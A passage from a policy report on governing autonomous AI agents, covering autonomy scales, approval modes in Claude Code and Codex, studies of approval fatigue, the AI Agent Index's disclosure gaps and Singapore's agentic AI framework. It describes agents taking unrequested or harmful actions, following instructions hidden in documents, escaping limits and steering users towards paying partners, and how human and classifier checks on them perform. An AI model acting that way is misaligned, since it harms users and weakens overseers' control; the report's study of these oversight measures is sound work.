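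*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a closer fit. On its scale from A0 to A4, an A2 agent takes a consequential action only after a person or an equivalent outside check approves it. The paper doesn't present these levels as universal. Depending on the scale, "level 3" can mean an agent that consults its user, one that needs approval for every action, or one that works mostly alone. A certificate would therefore be clearer if it named its scale and also said when the agent needs approval, in words such as "asks before every payment" that readers can understand without knowing the scale.

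A single autonomy level also doesn't measure how much an agent can affect. Besides autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on their power to affect their surroundings, the complexity of their goals and the range of tasks they can handle. They give the same autonomy level, A.3, to AlphaGo, which can only play Go, and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools. But AlphaGo gets E.1 for its power to affect its surroundings and Claude gets E.3, on a scale that ends at E.5.

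These dimensions have gaps too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated settings, settings where an AI acts through human intermediaries, and physical settings. A bank transfer that the travel agent makes by itself fits none of these well.

### When the agent or its user changes

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, object to governance that relies on fixed categories alone. The same model may summarise an article and then support a medical decision, so its risk depends on its use. Retraining on new data can change how a system behaves without changing its formal category. How much people rely on a system can also change. Engin and Hand describe credit-scoring systems that banks introduced to support human decisions, but that in practice came to make those decisions as reviewers deferred to their results.

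The same could happen with the travel agent. In the first month, a parent checks each payment request against the itinerary. By the sixth month, the parent approves each one within a second. The model, tools and environment haven't changed, so the level 4 certificate remains valid, yet in practice the family has something close to a level 5 agent. Gartner similarly warns that approvals can weaken under time pressure and fatigue.

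Engin and Hand propose tracking three dimensions over time: who makes the decisions, how independently the system operates, and who is responsible for the results. A hospital, for instance, could record how often doctors override a diagnostic system. A falling rate might mean that the doctors had handed over authority without anyone deciding they should, or that the system had improved. The hospital would have to check a sample of the accepted diagnoses to find out which.

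The main reply is that rules need thresholds. A bank's software must either allow a payment or block it, and a company must know whether it needs a permit. Engin and Hand largely accept this. They compare their approach to body mass index, a continuous measure that doctors divide at 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". They also concede that categories that change too often would create uncertainty for regulators and companies, and that there is no standard way to measure where an AI system falls on their three dimensions.

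Their proposal would therefore supplement a system of levels with monitoring. The criticism applies most strongly to autonomy certificates, because they must be renewed when the agent or its environment changes but not when a user stops paying attention. A certifier could set a date for reassessment or require periodic checks on approvals, but this would mean collecting more data about users.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

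The Washington researchers accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The possible exceptions they see are closed environments, such as simulations, where an agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter and consider full autonomy undesirable unless people have contained the system's effects, limited its capabilities and firmly aligned them with human aims.

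*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rejects full autonomy outright. Margaret Mitchell, who also led the work on model cards, and her co-authors at the AI company Hugging Face reviewed product marketing, industry surveys and research to compare the benefits and risks of agents at different levels of autonomy. They conclude that greater autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient but also increases the risks to privacy, security and safety. Errors can compound over many steps, and an agent that acts outside the limits its developers foresaw is harder to stop. They found no clear benefit that requires giving up all human control.

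They point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a strong argument for human checks on catastrophic, irreversible decisions, but weaker evidence for checks on an agent that sorts photographs. The review lists possible benefits and harms without measuring how often either occurs, so it supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy but can't show by how much.

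Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or that it is inherent to artificial general intelligence, which they hope would help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that humans should keep some control even over such systems.

Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy differently from level 5, however. They grade agents by how much of a program the model controls, and reserve the top level for systems that write and run their own code beyond preset limits. A level 4 research agent might qualify if its developers let it run any analysis code it wrote, even if it still asked its user for passwords. The travel agent would be a "multi-step agent", one level below the top, even if its developers removed the payment gate, because it uses only the tools they gave it. Mitchell and colleagues' ban would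 therefore not cover it, although it could then empty the family's bank account without asking anyone.

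## Approval settings in coding agents: how users grant autonomy in practice

Autonomy certificates are still a proposal, but coding agents already come with graded permissions, and there are published data on how people use them. A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user before each consequential action. Now, by default, a second AI model reviews those actions instead.

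### What each setting allows

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer settings that range from requiring approval for nearly every action to requiring none. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and OpenAI's later guide to its desktop app.

| Setting | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Reading project files, commands that only read | The user decides |
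| Claude Code: accept edits | Also edits and common file commands in the project folder | The user decides |
| Claude Code: plan | Reading project files | The user or a second model checks commands; edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Claude Code: auto | Reading files, edits in the project folder | A second model decides |
| Claude Code: don't ask | What Manual allows, plus anything the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
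| Claude Code: bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few actions still need approval or fail |
| Codex: read-only | Reading files | The user decides |
| Codex: ask for approval | Reading, edits and routine commands in the project folder | The user decides |
| Codex: auto-review | The same | A second model decides |
| Codex: full access | Everything | None left |

Claude Code's users can also write rules that allow, deny or require approval for particular kinds of action, and a deny rule holds in every mode. In auto mode the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, blocks certain actions by default, including changes to live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outsiders. The user can still approve some of these one at a time. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier also enforces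 limits that a user types into the conversation, such as an instruction to wait for review before releasing anything. Such a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

Codex has separate controls for action space and autonomy. A sandbox enforced by the operating system limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. By default, Codex has no network access and can write only in the project folder. It always asks before using an outside tool labelled as destructive, but this safeguard depends on the tool's maker applying the label honestly. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), OpenAI has retired its "untrusted" policy, under which Codex asked before running any command not known to be safe.

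Users can switch Claude Code's mode during a session by pressing two keys. An administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole company, and Anthropic can disable it remotely. In organisations that Anthropic has configured for US health-privacy law, sessions start in Manual unless someone chooses another mode. A settings file stored in a project can't switch on bypass mode, which stops the project's author from removing the checks on somebody else's agent.

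In Codex's desktop app, auto-review and full access appear in the menu only after the user enables them. Administrators on business plans can restrict which settings their staff may choose. OpenAI restricts its own staff's settings, so their agents must stay inside the sandbox and need approval before contacting an unfamiliar website.

### What users choose

The first large body of data is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These figures cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, when Claude Code still asked before each action by default.

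More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. Both increases may partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

The median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users were giving existing models more autonomy.

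Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people. An AI model read each transcript, listed the decisions and credited each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A prompt from someone the model rated a novice at the task led to about five actions, while one from an expert led to about twelve. The users who delegated the most steps were therefore often the best able to judge the result.

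In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, that 62% of users had used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August, and later on all of them, so automatic approval no longer means that a user chose it. Future figures therefore won't be comparable with February's.

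Developers report a similar drift. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 115, recruited mainly through professional contacts and online communities. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Still, about three-quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These are self-reports, so developers are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

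### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, can affect the first request as much as the hundredth.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

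Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That drop looks like fatigue, but fatigue from the session can't explain why testers who had seen few prompts still approved roughly five in six. Automation bias might explain it, and so might indifference, because the testers were not working on their own projects.

Other research suggests that people are less prone to automation bias when they have something at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on crowd workers who had no stake in what they were judging. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own field. Developers protecting their own code may therefore catch more than 13.6%, though they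 would need to catch far more to match the classifier.

In the experiment, human review also added little to the automated check, as testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

Some bad approvals have little to do with attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, actions had run under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Even an alert user can't judge a request to run a script without knowing what the script does.

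### Setting rules in advance

If frequent approval prompts wear people out, one remedy is to let them set permission rules once. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US adults who did not work in software. The tasks resembled those of the family's household agent and involved email, travel, purchases and personal data.

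Yan compared three ways of controlling an agent. Every participant supervised the same simulated day, in which the agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who decides | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
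|---|---|---|
| The participant approves or refuses every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows 8 actions and refers the other 10 to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant sets "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The difference between them and participants who approved actions one by one was statistically significant, but the difference between them and participants helped by a model was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

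The rules gave little protection because participants seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked about actions they had not requested, they approved 133 of 199. Participants who reviewed every action approved only 40% of the same seven requests. Fatigue is a poor explanation because the group with the most prompts was the most careful, although 18 prompts are far fewer than a developer may see in a day. For the family, a rule that the agent must ask before spending would also only postpone the decision.

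Not every approval in this experiment was a mistake. Between 84% and 100% of those asked, depending on the group, let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, a call nobody had requested but many people might welcome. Yan measured whether an action went beyond the task, which is easier to establish than whether the person would regret approving it.

### Two readings of a high approval rate

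On one reading, an approver who agrees 97% of the time provides much less protection than the term suggests, and is closer to an observer on the Washington scale.

Anthropic favours a second reading, in which experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises governments against requiring human approval of every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, against 3% of individual permission requests. This gives its reading some support, because people do push back when they have something substantial to judge.

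The rise in interruptions is weaker support than it first appears. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Stopping a harmful action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have done so. Monitoring also suits software, which people can test and often restore, better than payments, which go through before anyone can interrupt them.

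Anthropic's February study also counted Claude's own pauses as a form of oversight, because Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That argument has weakened since February, because auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification.

The first reading is better supported for single prompts. It is still unclear whether monitoring does better, because the interruption figures don't measure how often users who monitor an agent stop a harmful action in time.

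The approval rate alone can't show how well a reviewer catches dangerous requests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.0% of all requests, while one who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, would approve about 99.9%. Singapore's framework advises companies to monitor override rates, which have the same weakness.

The closest thing to outcome data comes from Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the comparison excludes sessions that were not flagged.

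A better study would randomly assign developers, working on their own projects, either to approve each step or to monitor the whole run. With the developers' general consent, researchers would plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions and record how many each group caught, how quickly, and how many useful actions it stopped by mistake. Following the same people from their first session to their hundredth would show whether users supervise better with experience or cautious users leave.

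### Who answers for an automated approval

When a user clicks "approve", there is a person to ask about the decision. In auto mode, a model approves or blocks actions using rules that Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic made this mode the default. The user could have left that mode, and the employer's administrator could have turned it off. If the agent then deletes a customer database, Anthropic, the user and the administrator can each blame one of the others.

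OpenAI calls auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate about what the agent can do, because the sandbox keeps the same limits. The swap matters more for accountability, since no person has judged the particular action. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety or replace review of sensitive operations. Users therefore remain responsible for noticing when an operation is sensitive, even though the mode is designed so that they don't have to watch.

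There is a strong case for holding the provider responsible for the check itself. Only the provider can see how the classifier fails across all users or change its default rules. The provider also benefits when agents run for longer. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more proposed code changes. Its August decision moved many people from approving actions to observing them, although the agent's task and tools had not changed. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, applies a similar principle to the companies behind self-driving cars.

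The employer and the user still choose the agent's task, the data it can reach and whether to keep manual approval for risky work. A reasonable division would hold the provider responsible when the automated check allows something its published rules block, and the employer responsible for what it chose to expose. This is possible because the rules are written down. OpenAI publishes its default reviewer policy, and Claude Code users can print the classifier's rule lists, but nobody can inspect a tired user's reasons for clicking "approve". However, a faulty rule can cause the same mistake in every session that relies on it.

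This division also requires records of who or what allowed each action. Codex can log every approval and refusal and whether it came from the user or the configuration, but OpenAI leaves this logging off by default. Salerno and colleagues surveyed developers about permissions, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what their agents had done.

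## The AI Agent Index: what developers disclose about their agents

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal about their coding agents, including the rules by which a second model approves or blocks an action. Most companies that sell agents publish much less. The best evidence on disclosure comes from the AI Agent Index, a public database that academics compile from what developers disclose about their products. The current edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and was revised in May. It covers 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025.

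### How the researchers built the Index

The team searched for significant agents with AI research tools and found 95 candidates. They compared the list with other databases and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. To be included, an agent had to reach at least level 2 on the Washington scale, which Feng, one of the Index's researchers, devised. It also had to make three or more tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer, and handle varied tasks.

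The researchers then kept only agents that matter commercially or publicly. An agent qualified if it had heavy search traffic or many followers on the code-sharing site GitHub, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry safety groups. It also had to be on public sale or free to download, usable without programming, and suited to general purposes. The last rule excluded GitHub Copilot, which only helps with code, but not Claude Code, which people can use for other work. The final 30 were 12 chat agents, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

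The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from public information and without running experiments. They wrote "None" where they could confirm that something didn't exist and "None found" where they had searched and found nothing. Companies had four weeks, from mid-December to 11 January, to correct their entries. About 23% replied, and only 4 of 30 made substantive comments.

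The counts are careful estimates and have changed over time. In February, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the team had found no information for 198 fields and had recorded security incidents or concerns for five agents. After the May revision, the figures were 227 and eight.

### What developers publish and what they leave out

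Of those 227 gaps, 135 are in the 240 safety fields. Gaps make up 56% of the safety fields and about 8% of the others.

| Type of agent | Usual level of autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (12 agents) | 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser (5 agents) | 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise (13 agents) | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once deployed | 69 of 104 (66%) |

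Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 have no published internal safety results and 23 have no information on third-party testing. Developers publish capability benchmark scores for nine. Half come under a company safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but a framework describes a company's intentions and doesn't report how a particular agent behaved in a test.

Only four agents have their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even that count may be too high. Staufer and colleagues count two in one of their case studies, and their entry for Claude Code relies on a section about agents in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. The distinction between a model and an agent matters because a model that refuses to help a fraudster in conversation may still follow instructions hidden in an invoice once it has access to a family's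 email and current account.

The total of 135 gaps may overstate the lack of disclosure, because one of the eight safety fields covers known incidents, and a blank there may mean that there were none. Claude Code is the only agent with all eight fields filled, partly because attackers had used it in an espionage campaign. The researchers recorded incidents or concerns for eight agents, so as many as 22 of the 135 gaps could be in this field. Without it, more than half of the remaining safety fields would still be blank.

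Outsiders often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent. For 21 of the 30 agents, the AI Agent Index found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave that disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so an airline that gets an order from one of them would see what looks like an order from a person.

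The AI Agent Index bases its autonomy levels on documentation and on use of the agents' interfaces, and most products span a range of levels. Enterprise platforms are the awkward case for regulators because an agent's autonomy can change after set-up. A business user works alongside the agent at level 1 or 2 while setting it up, but the finished agent may then run at level 5 whenever an email arrives. A rule based on how the product behaves during set-up would miss how it behaves when running on its own. The Index's website puts 13 agents at "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of them disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

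### ChatGPT Agent and Comet

Two entries show what a buyer or a regulator can learn from the Index. Perplexity advertises its browser agent, Comet, for jobs from "wrangling inboxes to ordering groceries, staying on top of finances to planning vacations", which is close to what the family wants from its household agent. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Agent for similar errands.

According to the AI Agent Index's entry, *ChatGPT Agent* runs at levels 2 to 4, works on a remote virtual computer and needs the user for some steps, such as checking out a shopping cart. OpenAI tested it for jailbreaks, hallucinations, prompt injection and help with cyberattacks, among other things, and an outside organisation, SecureBio, tested it for biological risks. Most of this information comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Of the entry's eight safety fields, only the one for incidents is empty.

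The AI Agent Index's entry for Perplexity's *Comet* has information in four of the eight safety fields. Staufer and colleagues found defences against prompt injection, a bug bounty programme, some account of which risks Perplexity had considered, and two reported vulnerabilities. They found no safety framework, test results or outside testing, and were unsure which model Comet uses. They put its autonomy at level 4 or 5 because they had never seen it ask for approval. For two agents in the chat group, Manus and Moonshot AI's agent, they found information on only one safety field each.

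A parent comparing ChatGPT Agent with Perplexity's Comet learns that one stops before paying and the other apparently doesn't, which may be enough to choose between them. A regulator tracing mistaken orders could identify ChatGPT Agent's because it signs its web requests cryptographically. Comet's would be harder to identify because its requests come from the user's own home connection. Comet's thin entry doesn't show that the product is unsafe, since Perplexity may run tests it doesn't publish.

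A full entry can also leave out what the reader needs. ChatGPT Agent's entry is strongest on catastrophic misuse, and it names many tests but gives hardly any scores. The family could not learn from either entry how often the agent books the wrong date. The Index's summary of outside testing lists three agents and omits ChatGPT Agent, although that agent's entry names SecureBio. Careful readers classified the same free text in two ways, which is a good argument for a form with fixed questions.

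### What a standard form would need

The designer of a disclosure form has to decide whether each report covers an organisation or a product. The OECD already runs a voluntary common reporting framework for organisations that develop advanced AI, and *Governing agentic AI*, a post on its website, covers what organisations have reported about governing agents. But a report on an organisation doesn't help a buyer choose between two of its products.

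Reporting on the model alone doesn't work either, because several companies usually share control of an agent. OpenAI makes both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use the agent. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which businesses use for sales and marketing, are more typical. HubSpot builds them on OpenAI's models and supplies templates, which its customers fill in. Customers also choose what triggers each agent. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation of the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

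Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, had already proposed a record in layers. Their "agent card" (not the Agent2Agent file of the same name) would cover the underlying system, the particular instance with its tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies involved. Applied to the household agent that a bank buys from a software company, a form on these lines might look like this:

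| Part of the form | Who fills it in | What it should state | When to report again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer | How often hidden instructions fool the model when it has tools | The model changes |
| Agent | Software company | Tools, payments it can make, when it asks for approval, test results for the whole agent | The model, a tool, a permission or a default approval setting changes |
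| Deployment | Bank | Its own limits, who handles complaints, serious incidents | A limit changes or an incident occurs |

Most answers on a disclosure form should be a choice or a number. In the Index, a filled field averages 14 words of prose, which is hard to compare across 30 products. The form could also forbid blanks, so that a company that hasn't commissioned outside tests would have to write "none" and readers wouldn't have to guess whether it tested in private. Chan and colleagues suggest that the detail should rise with the risk of the activity, so the form might have five questions for a calendar program and fifty for a payments agent.

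Claude Code shows why a yearly snapshot isn't enough. According to its entry, users must approve commands and file edits. Since August 2026, however, a second model has made most of those decisions by default, so the entry is now out of date on the product's most important safeguard. A form updated only when the model or the tools changed would not have recorded this change.

Someone must also be able to check developers' answers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. In Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she worries that people are talking about auditing before there are claims to audit. Some claims are easy to check. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison found a signature in a live request from ChatGPT Agent, and any website can verify such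 a signature against OpenAI's published key. Claims about conduct are harder to check. Anthropic states that its web crawlers respect websites' instructions not to collect their pages, but some site operators have described behaviour that appeared to ignore those instructions. Perplexity publishes the names its crawlers use, but the network company Cloudflare later reported that Perplexity was also using undeclared crawlers.

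Chan and colleagues propose three further measures that cover agents' conduct. An agent's actions would carry an identifier, automated monitoring would flag rule-breaking as it happens, and activity logs would let investigators reconstruct events later. If people reported an agent for running financial scams, a regulator could match the identifier on its transactions to its card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut it down. Banks and other services could refuse agents that lack an identifier, which would give developers a reason to adopt identifiers even if no law required them.

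These measures reduce privacy. A card for the family's own copy of the agent would list its goals, which would reveal a wedding in Lisbon and a budget of €1,500. Chan and colleagues would limit how much detail and how many records an outsider can see, and release names only for a good reason. They also point out that if useful services accept only agents from certified companies, those companies gain power over everyone who needs an agent.

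The same approach would protect trade secrets. HubSpot reports that outside specialists tried to break into Breeze but gives no method or results. It could publish the date and the number of serious flaws, and show the full report only to an authority. But companies might hide too much, as they can in US crash reports.

### Whose interests the agent serves

None of the Index's 45 fields covers whether a developer earns money from the choices its agent makes. Suppose the household agent books a hotel in Lisbon that pays the agent's provider a commission, when a cheaper and better-reviewed one is available nearby. The agent has stayed within its permissions, and a parent who approves the booking sees only the hotel it picked.

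*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that no rule requires developers or deployers to disclose conflicts of interest and that there is no standard way to do so. US guidelines on endorsements should in theory apply, but it is unclear whether regulators will apply them to agents. The brief's main example is Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which uses a customer's purchase history to recommend and buy products. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. The example shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer customers towards its own products, but not that its agent does so.

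Adding a field for commissions and partnerships would be easy. Genasci Smith and colleagues want that disclosure but don't think it is enough. It helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to, and it doesn't show them the options an agent passed over. The paper therefore proposes a legal duty of loyalty, like a lawyer's to a client, for companies whose agents act for consumers, starting in fields such as health care and finance. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users against the users' own interests, use collected data only for the task unless the user consents, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions.

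Someone would still have to detect a breach. The brief concedes that steering is invisible to its victims and usually costs each of them little, so few would sue. It recommends that companies also report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, but these reports may miss steering too because it may go unnoticed. A tester could look for it directly by giving an agent the same request with and without a paying partner among the options.

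### Selective, costly and risky disclosure

Companies tend to publish favourable information about themselves. Fischer and Presta (2026, *AI Goes Off Script*) observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes its limits. The first Index (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Agent Index*) did not score developers, partly because a company could improve its score with perfunctory or selective answers. Required questions about failures would make selective reporting harder. A company could still choose easy tests, so the disclosure form should ask how the tests were set up and who designed them.

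Small firms have a fairer complaint about cost, since a startup with six staff can't produce a system card like OpenAI's. Chan and colleagues suggest applying some duties only to businesses above a certain size and funding free, open tools for the paperwork, much as a nonprofit issues free security certificates to websites. But cost doesn't explain most of the gaps in the Index. The enterprise group has the largest share of them, and it includes large companies such as IBM, Salesforce and SAP.

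The hidden instructions that fooled an agent belong in the confidential part of a disclosure form, because attackers could use a public list of them to commit fraud. The success rate of those attacks should be public. It would help an attacker choose a target, but it would help a bank far more in deciding which agents to give access to its customers' accounts.

### Whether disclosure is improving

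The first Index described 67 systems at the end of 2024. Five of them (7.5%) had public results from internal safety evaluations. Five systems in the 2025 edition also had such results, but the share rose to about 17% because the list was shorter.

The lists also differ in scope, since the first included 18 academic projects and the second concentrated on prominent commercial products. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only nine fields carried over unchanged. Despite these differences, both lists show that a few large companies do most of the safety reporting. Casper and colleagues named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a year later Staufer and colleagues named the same companies plus Microsoft.

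Neither edition tests whether publishing the gaps in disclosure led any developer to fill them. In June 2026 the website still carried the 2025 edition. A new edition that kept the same products and questions could show whether developers are disclosing more, though any increase might be due to new laws or pressure from large customers.

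## Singapore: a voluntary framework that matches permissions to risk

Singapore's government has set out in detail what it would like companies to do about AI agents, but it lets them choose whether to do it. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026. IMDA, the agency that wrote it, published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated that version on 5 June.

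The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It is voluntary, although ordinary law still applies to what a company's agents do. Its four areas of advice are limiting an agent's risks before it runs, keeping people accountable for it, building technical controls, and preparing the people who use it.

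### A grid of action space and autonomy

IMDA places agents on a grid, with action space on one axis and autonomy on the other. It defines autonomy as how far an agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal. Four software-engineering agents illustrate the corners.

| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists the files in a directory but needs approval to read one; can't write files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
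| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; can't write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes by itself |

An agent with read-only access to every file can misdiagnose a fault without breaking anything. If an agent is allowed to change files, it can do damage, but a person must approve each step or a fixed procedure must permit it.

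IMDA's idea of autonomy differs from the Washington scale's because IMDA counts detailed instructions as a limit on autonomy. Suppose a payroll agent follows a set script and pays 400 salaries overnight with nobody watching. It would rank low on IMDA's axis but at level 5 on the Washington scale, because its user only observes. IMDA has a point, since an agent on a script is easier to predict. But a company could use the same reasoning to describe an unattended agent as low in autonomy, and a script protects people only if the software enforces it.

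For human involvement, IMDA condenses the five Washington levels into four degrees:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** The human approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent asks before significant steps, such as making a payment, and the human can pause it or take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent asks only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
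- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its work afterwards.

The household agent would pass from collaborating to operating with approval if the parents stopped checking every payment and checked only those above €100.

### What raises the risk

An organisation that follows the framework estimates how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. The harm is greater if the agent handles sensitive data, particularly if it remembers that data between sessions. It is also greater if the agent can change records as well as read them, or can't easily undo its actions. An agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but emailing a customer or entering into a contract may create an obligation. The harm also depends on the field, since a wrong payment is worse than a poor summary of an internal meeting.

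An agent is more likely to cause harm when it has more autonomy or a more complex task. For example, pulling action points out of a transcript is easier than applying a subtle data-sharing policy to requests from strangers. Access to outside systems raises both the likelihood and severity of harm, since the agent can leak data to those systems and attackers can use them to feed it false instructions.

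IMDA attaches no weights or thresholds to these factors, so two companies could both follow the advice and give the same agent different permissions. Each company also decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable, although some of that risk falls on outsiders, such as a landlord whose rent payment is misdirected.

### One agent, three tiers

The fullest worked example comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. It replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent that reads every request (a "ticket") and either resolves it or sends it to a person. Before the launch, Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be for each type of ticket, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the answers to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

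| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status queries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the employee who asked is satisfied, and closes the ticket; no engineer takes part |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Checks logs, finds the probable cause and writes up a fix; an engineer must approve it before anything runs |
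| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

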